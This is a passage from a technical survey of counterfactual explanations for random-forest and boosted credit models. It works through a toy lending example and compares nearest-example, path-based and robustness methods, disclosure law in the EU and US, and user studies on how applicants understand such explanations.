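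In the lender's case, suppose ε is 0.3. The applicant can't go straight to P2, which is 0.445 away, but P4 is only 0.175 away, and P2 is 0.27 from P4. FACE can therefore reach P2 through P4, even though the forest rejects P4. P4 is 24 and has a tenure of three years. Counting in whole years, the applicant will have a tenure of four at 24 if they stay in their job and at most two if they leave, so they can never match P4, although they could match P2 by changing jobs at the right time. The files describe different people at one moment, so a chain of similar people is not necessarily a route that one person can follow. A strict rule would remove the connection to P4, and FACE would find no path until the lender increased ε.

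The endpoint of a FACE path is a training example, so it is never closer to the applicant than the nearest example that meets the same conditions. Poyiadzi and colleagues accept the extra distance to get a path through dense data and a more confident prediction. They demonstrated FACE with neural networks on a small artificial dataset and on handwritten digits, but did not report how much distance it adds.

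FACE also needs a lot of memory on large datasets. A table of all pairs of 45,000 people has about two billion entries and takes up 16 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The experiments in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore give FACE only a sample of the data, which can remove the intermediate points its paths depend on. Later work reduces the problem in other ways. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) starts from a known counterfactual and builds a small graph between it and the source instance. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) estimates the density with a Bayesian network and adds up the negative log-likelihood along the path.

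### Neighbours that share leaves

All of these methods compare people by their features, so the result depends on how the features are scaled and on features that the forest ignores. One can instead compare people by the leaves they reach. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (2026) describes Breiman's original measure, the share of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf.

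The applicant shares all three leaves with P4, one with P1, one with P2 and none with P3. An approved borrower can share at most one leaf with the applicant. The applicant has no votes for approval and needs two, so at least two trees must place an approved borrower in a different leaf. The measure ignores age, because no tree tests it, and needs no divisors. But it does not distinguish P1 from P2, and a 60-year-old with P2's tenure and income would be just as close as P2.

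Harvey, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest*, use a refined measure called RF-GAP, which gives more weight to sharing a leaf with few training examples than with many. For training example i, it uses only the trees whose training sample did not include i. The closeness of example j to example i is

p_ij = (1/|S_i|) · Σ_t c_j(t) / |M_i(t)|,

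where S_i is the set of those trees and the sum runs over the ones in which i and j share a leaf. M_i(t) is the collection of training examples in that leaf of tree t, counting repeats, and c_j(t) is how often j occurs in that tree's training sample. If a leaf holds four examples and j is one of them, the tree contributes 1/4. The distance between i and j is then 1 divided by the average of p_ij and p_ji.

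When the nearest example with the opposite class is very different from the starting example, Harvey and colleagues move towards it in stages. From each example, they go to the nearest one with a higher predicted score, stopping when the class changes or no higher-scoring example is left. To explain the result, they count how many of the forest's splits the path crosses for each feature.

They tested the approach on the German Credit data with a forest of 1,000 trees. For each of 500 test cases, they found the nearest example of the other class under RF-GAP or Euclidean distance, then copied its most important features into the case. They ranked the features either by the number of splits crossed or by Shapley values, a common way to divide a prediction among features. RF-GAP with split counts changed the prediction most often, no matter how many features they copied.

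In one case, the forest gave an applicant a 49% probability of being a good risk. Copying only the neighbour's age, 42 instead of 34, raised it to 52% and changed the predicted class. This explanation is short, but the applicant would have to wait eight years to act on it. The test also has a weak baseline, because Harvey and colleagues did not compare RF-GAP with a weighted l1 distance. The forest was right in 74% of test cases, while predicting a good risk for everyone would be right for about 70% of the people in this dataset.

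*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (Luzio, 2026) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up one score per tree. If two people share a leaf, that tree contributes nothing to the difference between their scores. For each of the other trees, Luzio assigns the difference to the feature at the split where the two people's paths separate. For one rejected applicant in the HELOC home-loan data, the score gap to an approved example was 2.73, of which 2.26 was assigned to the share of available credit already in use. Changing that feature alone would raise the applicant's score by only 1.11, because other features also affect which leaves the applicant reaches.

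Luzio's method, COACH, looks for an approved training example that shares many leaves with the applicant, and adds a penalty for l1 distance. On the HELOC data, its answers were closer to real approved cases than NICE's: the average distance to the five nearest was 1.83 for COACH and 2.36 for NICE. But COACH changed 58% of the features, compared with 14% for NICE. Choosing an approved example at random instead hardly reduced the share of valid answers. The leaf comparison mainly shortened the list of changes, while the ordinary l1 penalty kept the answers close to the data.

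Luzio then tested how many of these counterfactuals still lead to approval if people change only what they can. He labelled features such as age as fixed or able to change in only one direction, restored the applicant's own value wherever a suggested change was impossible, and ran the model again. The table gives the share of applicants who would still be approved. Before he restored these values, the share was at least 92% for COACH, NICE and FACE on every dataset, and 78% to 100% for Feature Tweaking.

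| Method | HELOC | Taiwan credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH, limits considered when choosing the example | 65% | 32% | 75% |
| COACH, limits applied afterwards | 55% | 9% | 71% |
| NICE, limits applied afterwards | 37% | 12% | 74% |
| FACE, limits applied afterwards | 34% | 19% | 77% |
| Feature Tweaking, limits applied afterwards | 21% | 9% | 89% |

Luzio concludes that applying the limits afterwards does most harm to answers with few changes, because removing one change leaves little else. The table supports this only for HELOC. When all methods apply the limits afterwards, COACH does no better than NICE or FACE on the other two datasets, and it does worst on Adult. Applying the limits from the start makes a larger and more consistent difference. Luzio did this only for COACH, but a lender could do the same with NICE by restricting its choice of neighbour to borrowers whose profiles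 the applicant could reach within the limits.

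## Whether the answer survives retraining

The lender's forest would approve the applicant after seven more years in the job, but by then the lender will probably have retrained it many times. Even if an applicant needs only a few more months, the lender may have a new model by then that rejects the profile described in the letter.

Thresholds depend on the values in the training data, so a few new borrowers can move them. Suppose several borrowers with nine years in the job default, and Tree 1's threshold moves from 8 to 9.5. A tenure of 9 then gets only Tree 3's vote, and the forest rejects (22, 9, 30). It also rejects P1, a real borrower with a tenure of 9 and an income of 42. P2 keeps its approval, but would lose it if Tree 3's income threshold rose from 60 to 65. P3 has all three votes and is well past every threshold, so neither change affects it.

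A minimum-norm counterfactual is especially fragile because the search stops once just enough trees vote for approval, and it moves each feature only just past a threshold. The nearest example can also be fragile because it is the approved borrower most similar to the rejected applicant.

### How many answers survive

Dutta and colleagues measured this with XGBoost models for the German Credit and HELOC home-loan data. They found counterfactuals for one model, trained new models, and counted how many counterfactuals kept their predicted class under the new models. In the mildest test, they dropped one training example from German Credit or ten from HELOC. In another, they changed one setting, such as the number or depth of the trees. The table gives the share that stayed valid when the methods minimised l1 distance. Feature Tweaking and FOCUS compute new points, while FACE returns a real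 example at the end of a path through dense data.

| Change to the model | Feature Tweaking | FOCUS | Nearest example | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, one example dropped | 72.9% | 72.8% | 92.5% or 84.4% | 84.4% or 92.5% |
| German Credit, one setting changed | 56.4% | 53.7% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| HELOC, ten examples dropped | 71.1% | 77.8% | 85.3% | 98.9% |
| HELOC, one setting changed | 49.9% | 37.1% | 71.3% | 89.7% |

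Two cells have alternatives because the paper's introduction gives 92.5% for nearest examples and 84.4% for FACE, while its appendix swaps the two figures. The appendix is probably right, since FACE beats the nearest example in every other row. Either way, removing a single borrower from the training data invalidated more than a quarter of the computed counterfactuals.

Real examples survived retraining more often than computed points in all four tests. In a harsher test, Dutta and colleagues trained the original model on one half of the training data and the new models on the other half. Nearest examples then survived only slightly more often than FOCUS's points, at 35.1% compared with 29.5% on HELOC and 65.9% compared with 65.7% on German Credit. FACE's examples survived much more often than either, at 89.4% on HELOC and 84.5% on German Credit.

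This test may underestimate how often real examples survive retraining. If the examples came from the first half, the new models were not trained on them, whereas a lender would normally keep its old borrowers in the training data.

### The stability score

Dutta and colleagues wanted to identify fragile counterfactuals without retraining. They sample K random points z around the counterfactual x', run the current model M on each, and calculate

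R(x', M) = mean of M(z) − standard deviation of M(z),

where M(z) is the model's score for the desired class, between 0 and 1. The mean is low if the model is unsure or a threshold is close. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises areas where the score varies a lot. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and called x' stable if R was at least a threshold τ.

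For the lender, M can be the share of trees that approve. With the lender's divisors, a standard deviation of 0.1 is 5 years of age, 4 years of tenure and 10,000 of income. A very large sample would give these scores:

| Point | l1 distance | Votes to approve | Average share of votes nearby | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (22, 9, 30) | 0.175 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| (22, 2, 61) | 0.31 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
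| (22, 9, 46) | 0.335 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| P2 (26, 3, 64) | 0.445 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| P1 (31, 9, 42) | 0.475 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| P3 (45, 15, 70) | 1.185 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The point (22, 9, 46) has a unanimous vote, but its score is low because it is just past two thresholds. If τ is 0.7, only P3 is stable, and it is 2.7 times as far from the applicant as P2.

The score works less well for categorical features. Trees split one-hot columns at 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never moves a value across that threshold, so the score doesn't test what happens when the category changes.

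### RobX

The nearest stable example can be far away, so Dutta and colleagues also look for stable points on the way to it. Their procedure, RobX, can start from any method's answer:

1. Return the counterfactual if it passes the stability test.
2. Otherwise, find the few training examples nearest to it that the model approves and that pass the test.
3. Move from the counterfactual towards each of these examples in small steps, and stop at the first point that passes.
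4. Return whichever of these points is closest to the source instance.

Starting from (22, 9, 30), RobX would move towards P3 in steps of 5% of the distance and stop 65% of the way there, at about (37, 13, 56). This point is 0.835 from the applicant, which is closer than P3, but unlike P3 it does not describe a real borrower. It also adds 15 years to the applicant's age, although no tree tests age. Dutta and colleagues leave the handling of features that a person cannot change for future work.

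The next table gives results for the test on the other half of the data. Dutta and colleagues used the local outlier factor to classify each point as typical or an outlier. The outlier score is the average of these labels, with +1 for a typical point and −1 for an outlier, so a score of 0.8 means 90% of the points were typical.

| Method | HELOC: l1 cost | Still valid | Outlier score | German Credit: l1 cost | Still valid | Outlier score |
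|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking | 0.19 | 18.7% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 55.7% | 0.93 |
| FOCUS | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 65.7% | 0.93 |
| Nearest example | 0.96 | 35.1% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 65.9% | 1.00 |
| FACE | 2.86 | 89.4% | 0.68 | 2.65 | 84.5% | 0.57 |
| Nearest stable example | 1.89 | 100% | 0.81 | 2.92 | 100% | 0.85 |
| RobX from Feature Tweaking | 1.55 | 100% | 0.92 | 2.17 | 92.6% | 1.00 |
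| RobX from nearest example | 1.61 | 100% | 0.93 | 2.21 | 97.7% | 1.00 |

On HELOC, requiring stability doubled the distance to the nearest example and raised the share of answers that survived retraining from about a third to 100%. RobX's answers also all survived, and they were somewhat closer. On German Credit, RobX had a larger advantage in distance, but a few of its answers did not survive.

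Real examples had better outlier scores than the computed points on HELOC, but results on German Credit were mixed. The nearest example scored highest there, while the nearest stable example and FACE's examples scored lower than the computed points. A real borrower can be unusual, and requiring stability may select applicants with exceptionally strong files.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Dutta and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability that a new model rejects a stable training example:

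Pr(M_new(x') < 0.5) ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

V is the largest standard deviation that the new models' scores can have at any training example. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the limit is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so at most one stable example in five would lose its approval.

The formula assumes that the new models' average score at x' is higher than the stability score and that their standard deviation there is at most V. In the example, the average is then above 0.7, so a score below 0.5 is more than two standard deviations below it. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a random quantity falls k or more standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 1/5 when k is 2.

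In practice, nobody knows V without training new models, and the limit depends heavily on it. Raising V from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the limit from 20% to 50%. The limit can also be far above the observed failure rate. With V = 0.1 and the τ of 0.65 that Dutta and colleagues used for HELOC, up to 31% of stable examples could fail, but none did in the l1 test.

The assumption about the average is reasonable if the new data resemble the old. It fails if, say, a recession leads the lender to reject borrowers it would once have approved. Dutta and colleagues prove that no counterfactual can survive every possible change, because a change could reverse the prediction in every leaf. The assumption about V covers only training examples, so the limit doesn't apply to the points RobX finds between them.

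A lender could check both assumptions by training a few dozen models and looking at their scores for each stored borrower. But it could then count how many of the models approve the borrower, and it wouldn't need the formula.

### Equally accurate models

Dutta and colleagues base the assumption about V on evidence from *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020). Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. A lender might have deployed any of them, so its choice can be nearly arbitrary from the applicant's point of view.

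Pawelczyk and colleagues trained linear models and random forests on HELOC and another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. They computed counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others with similar error rates. Two of their methods minimised the change to the input, while a third used an autoencoder to keep its counterfactuals close to the data. The autoencoder's counterfactuals required larger changes but stayed valid more often under almost all the other models. They did slightly worse only when moved from forests to linear models on HELOC.

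One applicant's results suggest why. The applicant had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late. A method that minimised the change recommended one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late but two more that were 60 to 89 days late. The autoencoder's answer had no late payments, like most people whom the model correctly classified as good borrowers. Any sensible credit model should give a better score for having no late payments, while the other recommendation relies on a quirk of one model.

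This is evidence for moving towards typical approved borrowers, but not for choosing an existing training example, because the autoencoder generates new points. The nearest training example may be much closer to the boundary.

### The same data, a different forest

Retraining a random forest on the same data with a different random seed gives a different forest, because training draws a random sample of borrowers for each tree and a random set of features for each split. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, measured how this affects the exact closest points found by OCEAN, the mixed-integer method. They trained two forests on identical data, each with 100 trees of depth up to 4, and checked whether the first forest's counterfactuals were still valid under the second.

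| Dataset | Still valid, 100 trees | Still valid, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 92% |
| Phishing | 80% | 89% |
| Adult | 62% | 59% |
| Students | 39% | 53% |
| German Credit | 35% | 47% |
| Online news | 32% | 49% |
| Credit card | 27% | 39% |
| Spambase | 17% | 24% |

Let p be the probability that a newly trained tree approves the counterfactual. The trees are trained independently, so the number of approvals in a new forest of N trees follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and p. The closest point usually has just enough votes to be approved, which suggests that p is about one half. A new forest then has a roughly even chance of approving it, however many trees the forest has, which is why extra trees help so little.

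Most of the results are below 50%. The search probably selects points that happened to get more approving votes from the first forest than they would from most forests. Results were better on COMPAS and Phishing because the predictions depend largely on a few features that take few values, so a counterfactual usually has to change something that most forests treat alike.

Forel and colleagues also tested plausibility measures and found that isolation-forest constraints and outlier penalties moved the answers farther from the original input but did not reliably make them more robust. This seems to conflict with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, but a search with a plausibility constraint still stops at the first plausible point that wins a bare majority of the trees' votes. Robustness probably depends on distance from the decision boundary, and a plausible point may still be close to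 it.

### Asking for a higher score

The simplest remedy is to require more than a bare majority. Forel and colleagues calculate the threshold from the binomial distribution, by finding the p for which

Pr(Binomial(N, p) ≤ N/2) = α,

where α is the acceptable risk that the next forest rejects the counterfactual. They then require at least a share p of the current forest's trees to approve. With 100 trees, a risk of 10% requires 57 votes and a risk of 1% requires 62. With 400 trees, a 10% risk requires only about 53% of the votes, so a larger forest does help once the threshold takes its size into account.

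This needs no new training, and OCEAN can solve it by changing one number. It reached the target on every dataset except Spambase, usually with a small increase in distance. Because the current votes only estimate p, Forel and colleagues also offer a version with an extra safety margin, which reached the target on Spambase. In a separate test, they trained the first forest on 80% of the data and the second on all of it. The simple threshold also fell short on German Credit and the student data, the two smallest datasets, but the version with the safety margin worked.

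The calculation assumes that the trees are independent and each casts one vote. In a boosted model, each tree corrects the ones before it, so the formula doesn't apply. One can still ask for a higher score, as Dutta and colleagues did by running FOCUS on their XGBoost models with a stricter cut-off. These are the HELOC results for the test on the other half of the data:

| Required score | l1 cost | Still valid | Outlier score |
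|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2% | −0.01 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 98.9% | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 100% | −0.70 |

Requiring a score of 0.7 made the answers far more robust than the nearest examples and only about 60% as far away, but half of the answers were outliers. At 0.8, 85% were outliers. Applying RobX to the answers for 0.7 brought the outlier score back up to 0.70 and raised validity to 99.9%, with a distance of 1.38. On German Credit, requiring a score of 0.8 hardly affected plausibility, but only 83.9% of the answers remained valid.

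FOCUS does not account for plausibility, so part of this problem may come from the method. An exact solver can require both a higher score and a typical point. If the required score is too high, there may be no answer, because an ensemble's output takes only certain values and may never reach, for example, 0.9.

For the lender, the only stricter rule is a unanimous vote. The closest point is then (22, 9, 46), at a distance of 0.335 instead of 0.175. This point would stay approved if any one tree changed its vote, but its low stability score suggests that two trees could change at once.

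Forel and colleagues found that RobX did not give robust answers on Spambase, the only dataset they tried it on. They wrote their own version because there was no public code. They tested values of τ only up to 0.7, while Dutta and colleagues used 0.93 for German Credit, so the result may depend on τ. It still shows that a lender can't rely on RobX without testing it.

### Training the next models in advance

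More recent methods estimate robustness by training plausible replacements for the model. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduces BetaRCE, which works with any kind of model, including tree ensembles. The user decides which changes to expect, such as new data, settings or random seeds, and trains a sample of models with those changes. BetaRCE counts how many of them give the counterfactual the intended prediction and calculates a lower limit on the share of all such models that would. If the limit is too low, it looks for a more robust point nearby.

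For example, suppose the lender trains 32 forests and wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of future forests would approve. All 32 must then approve, because a single rejection reduces the lower confidence limit to about 88%. Because the same 32 forests can be used for every applicant, the lender could run them once on all its stored borrowers and retrieve only those all 32 approve. This would give a real and robust example without a stability score.

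Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared BetaRCE, RobX and other methods under eight kinds of change, from deleting a few training examples to replacing the model's architecture. Across four datasets, the average share of counterfactuals that survived was 52% to 68% for Wachter and colleagues' method, 82% to 95% for nearest examples, 97% to 99% for BetaRCE and practically 100% for RobX. On HELOC, with τ set to the median stability score of the approved training examples, RobX's answers were only 12% farther away than the nearest examples. Raising τ to the 90th percentile added another 43% to the distance with no visible gain.

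These results support checking real examples for stability, and the median is a sensible first choice for τ. But all the models were neural networks, because two of the methods require them, so the experiments by Dutta and colleagues and by Forel and colleagues are still more direct evidence for tree ensembles. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) presents a related method that learns where a set of retrained models agree. It could in principle use trees, but its tests cover only neural networks and logistic regression.

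Two other papers from 2026 do deal with trees. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) searches for one change that several models all accept within a fixed budget, using a mixed-integer program when the models are decision trees. Such a change may not exist, and requiring more diverse models to agree can make finding one much less likely. A lender choosing between several candidate models could use this method to check whether any advice within the budget would hold for all of them.

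Zhang, Quost and Masson (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests*, use a forest that abstains when it is uncertain. It treats each leaf as if it had s extra borrowers whose outcomes are unknown. If three of five borrowers in a leaf repaid and s is 2, the repayment probability is between 3/7 and 5/7, so that tree doesn't count as a firm vote for approval. A counterfactual needs firm votes from more than half of the trees, weighted by their importance. This requirement adds a safety margin that is larger where there are fewer data, although Zhang and colleagues designed it to resolve uncertain predictions, not to survive retraining.

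### Whether an explanation should outlast its model

Dutta and colleagues want counterfactual explanations to remain valid after small changes to the model, such as retraining on similar data. They accept that an explanation, which describes the model that made the decision, need not hold for a drastically different model. If the economy shifts and the lender changes its criteria, they think applicants should receive new explanations.

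The objection holds for explanations that people use to understand or contest a decision. If the applicant wants to know why this forest rejected them, the closest valid point is the accurate answer, even if retraining moves the threshold. P3 would mislead them, because it suggests that approval required 15 years in the job and an income of 70.

Forel and colleagues argue that fragile counterfactuals fail even as explanations, because a point that another forest trained on the same data would reject reflects only training noise. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about lending from such a point, but the noise helped decide this applicant's case. Someone contesting the decision may well want to know that a different random seed could have reversed it.

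Advice is different because the applicant acts on it now and a later model evaluates the result. The lender could promise to approve anyone who reaches the values stated in their letter, whatever the new model predicts. Dutta and colleagues reject this because of the storage it needs and because two nearly identical applicants could get different decisions. Storage seems a minor problem, since each letter contains only a few numbers. The unequal treatment is more serious, but a time limit on the promise would reduce it. Breaking the promise would also be unfair to someone who had spent a year following the lender's advice.

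## Which kind of answer people can use

The applicant's purpose determines whether to give a computed point or a real borrower as the answer, and whether that answer must still hold after the model is retrained. An answer that helps someone understand or contest a decision can be useless for planning what to change.

### Understanding, contesting and planning

An auditor who wants to understand how the forest behaves should search for the closest valid point without constraints. The point (22, 9, 30) is useless as advice, but it shows that the forest can approve an applicant on tenure alone and never compares tenure with age. An applicant who typed 9 instead of 2 by mistake would get the loan, so the lender should check for such entries before it runs the forest. A search with a rule about tenure and age would not have found this problem, and neither would a search of the lender's correct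 records.

Someone contesting a decision needs an answer about the model that made it and the data it used. They can then check the figures in their file or object that a factor should not count. Rules that make sense for advice, such as keeping the applicant's sex fixed, can do harm here because the search cannot then reveal whether changing sex alone would reverse the prediction.

An error in the applicant's data may also stay hidden if the lender gives only one counterfactual. Suppose the applicant earned 61 but a clerk typed 30. An answer about tenure would give the applicant no reason to check their income, so the lender should report the smallest change in each feature that can reverse the decision by itself. For this applicant, that means reporting both changing tenure to 9 and changing income to 61.

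Someone planning a change needs a target that they can reach and that is likely to get the desired prediction from a later model, even if it is slightly farther away.

### What lenders have to explain

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Wachter and colleagues had found no such right in the General Data Protection Regulation. In the case, C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

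Under a European Court ruling, the customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) reproduces the ruling in *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025).

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but the Court did not make such counterfactuals compulsory. Sending people only the algorithm is not enough. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for financial service providers that an explanation must address the individual case and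 that a general description will probably not suffice.

According to the law blog Data Protection Report's summary of the judgment, *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), the right exists primarily so that people can express their view and contest the decision. An accurate answer about the model that was used serves that purpose better than a safer target for the borrower to aim for next year. But neither a computed point nor a real borrower's data shows the procedure behind the decision, so a lender would be unwise to send only a counterfactual.

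If a lender believes that the information it must disclose to an applicant contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Using a training example as the explanation could raise this problem, because the example is a real borrower's record.

US lenders that refuse credit must disclose their principal reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes "principal reasons" as an established alternative to counterfactuals that also points to specific features. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against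 the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

Under the rule quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The circular was guidance about the duty to give reasons, and the duty itself comes from the regulation.

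The official comment does not mention counterfactuals, but it affects how a lender could use them. P2 differs from the applicant in age, tenure and income, but no tree tests age, so the lender could not give age as a reason. The lender also must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Changing either tenure or income would have led to approval, so a lender that named only the feature changed in the closest computed point might leave out a principal reason.

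One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. This resembles a search for the nearest example but uses a group, so one borrower's unusual income has less influence. A forest doesn't give each factor its own score, so the lender would first need a way to divide the forest's prediction among the features.

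### Learning from closest points and from real examples

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared the two kinds of answer most directly, in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. They recruited 100 people online to play a game about feeding aliens. Players started with a pack of ten aliens and, in each of 12 rounds, chose up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree used these choices to predict how much the pack would grow or shrink. Players were not told that more leaves from plant 2 helped only when combined with one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5.

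After every second round, players saw diets that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such diet, and the other saw diets taken from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the training examples to teach people more about which diets worked. After excluding people who failed attention and data-quality checks, they analysed 40 players who saw closest points and 34 who saw training examples.

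The closest points worked better, but only in the last two rounds, when the group that saw them had significantly larger packs, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly over the game as a whole. They also took about equally long to decide and gave similar ratings for how helpful the feedback was.

When asked which plants mattered, the group that saw examples classified 3.2 of the five correctly and the other group 2.9. This difference was not significant either, but only the examples group did significantly better than guessing. The closest points may therefore have helped people choose well without helping them say why. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes seemed more plausible to players and were easier to take in.

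Players in the game could combine the leaves however they liked, so a closest point could not describe anything impossible. This removed the main advantage of real examples. The result supports small changes where every combination is possible, but a loan applicant's age and work history limit each other. The model was also a single tree with a maximum depth of 4.

In another experiment, the two kinds of answer coincided. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) asked people to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications a logistic regression had rejected. Each CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible.

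They saw either the nearest accepted CV or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. The dataset contained every possible CV, so the nearest accepted example was also the closest valid point. The main experiment, with 100 participants in the analysis, gave these results:

| Measure | Nearest accepted CV | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
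| Semesters needed, timetable did not suit the advice | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |

Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when its courses took three semesters and another plan would have taken two. Upadhyay and colleagues then showed participants two counterfactuals. More students were accepted than with reason codes, but acceptance still took longer when the timetable did not suit the advice. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's circumstances faces the same problem. It may recommend a higher income to someone who can't work more hours because they look after a child. People's preference for counterfactuals does not show that they will make better plans with them.

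### Ranges instead of points

Two of the recent user studies used tree ensembles. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, trained a random forest on loan applications and showed 252 people explanations of its rejections. Some saw a single point that the forest would have approved. Others saw a range for each feature, chosen so that the forest approved every combination of values within the ranges.

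Participants answered 12 questions about which changes would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which small change would put an approval at risk. Those who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw points. The range group was also more satisfied and trusted the algorithm's decisions somewhat more. The format of the explanation (table, sentence or diagram) did not significantly affect the number of correct answers.

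Part of this advantage comes from the study's design, since many of the questions required information that a range contains and a point lacks. But the wrong answers also show how people misread points. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the point, as if being close enough meant approval. The lender's applicant could make the same mistake with either kind of counterfactual. With an income of 60 and P2's age and tenure, they would closely resemble P2, but the forest would reject them.

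The lender can avoid this by writing that an income above 60 leads to approval at any age and with any tenure.

Liedeker and colleagues used XGBoost in their 2026 study of how people rated counterfactuals. Of the seven measures they calculated, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating across all datasets (r = 0.31). The trust score is a counterfactual's average distance to the nearest training cases of another class, divided by its distance to those of its predicted class. A high score means the counterfactual lies clearly among cases of its predicted class.

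This would favour typical approved borrowers over points just across the boundary only if Liedeker and colleagues reversed their rating scale, on which 1 was the best answer. The average distance to the five nearest training cases of any class showed almost no correlation.

The study also tested whether combinations of the measures could predict the ratings. In the example described in detail, the best combination explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction with explanations about heart disease. Most combinations explained far less, and using more than three or four measures did not help. A lender therefore can't rely on distance, sparsity and plausibility, even combined, instead of testing explanations with applicants.

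Nobody seems to have tested closest points against retrieved examples on a random forest or boosted model with features that can form impossible combinations. Neither VanNostrand and colleagues nor Liedeker and colleagues compared the two. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to choose between loan recommendations in 2025, but used a single decision tree and computed all the options rather than retrieving any.

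### Whether a precedent is easier to trust

Harvey and colleagues argue that real cases suit people in finance, who are used to reasoning from precedents. Such people may find it more natural to hear how an application differs from similar accepted ones than to hear that a feature contributed 40% to the decision. This is plausible for a loan officer, who can check P2's file, but an applicant has to take the lender's word that P2 exists.

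In the alien game, Kuhl and colleagues presented both kinds of feedback in the same way, so they did not test whether people trust an example more when they know it is real. The ratings provide no evidence that the contents of real examples are more convincing by themselves.

A full profile also doesn't show which difference mattered. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge this, so they count the forest's splits between the two cases. On the straight line from the applicant to P2, income crosses two thresholds, at 45 and 60, while age and tenure cross none. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that P2's age and extra year in the job made no difference to the prediction.

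A simpler check is to set one of the borrower's values back to the applicant's and run the forest again:

| Borrower | Age back to 22 | Tenure back to 2 | Income back to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | approve | reject | approve |
| P2 | approve | approve | reject |
| P3 | approve | approve | approve |

For P1, only tenure matters, and for P2, only income. P3's tenure and income are each enough for approval, so the forest rejects P3 only if both go back to the applicant's values. P3's row could mislead, because it looks as if none of the differences mattered. The lender should therefore also test combinations, or put values back one after another and keep each change that leaves the approval in place.

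With this addition, the objection to precedents is much weaker. But the remaining explanation for P2 is that a higher income leads to approval, which the applicant could have learned from a computed point. P2 also provides evidence that someone in the files had such an income at 26, but this helps only if the applicant believes the record and the lender can share it without compromising P2's privacy.

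### What neither answer promises

The lender could send the applicant either of these sentences:

- "We would have approved your application if you had earned 61,000 instead of 30,000."
- "We would have approved someone four years older than you, with one more year in their job and an income of 64,000."

The sentence about 61,000 gives the applicant a clear target but omits the other route, seven more years in the job. It also doesn't show how many 22-year-olds earn that much. The sentence about P2 describes a combination that occurred, but the applicant can't tell from it that income made the difference, that 61,000 would have been enough, or whether P2 repaid the loan.

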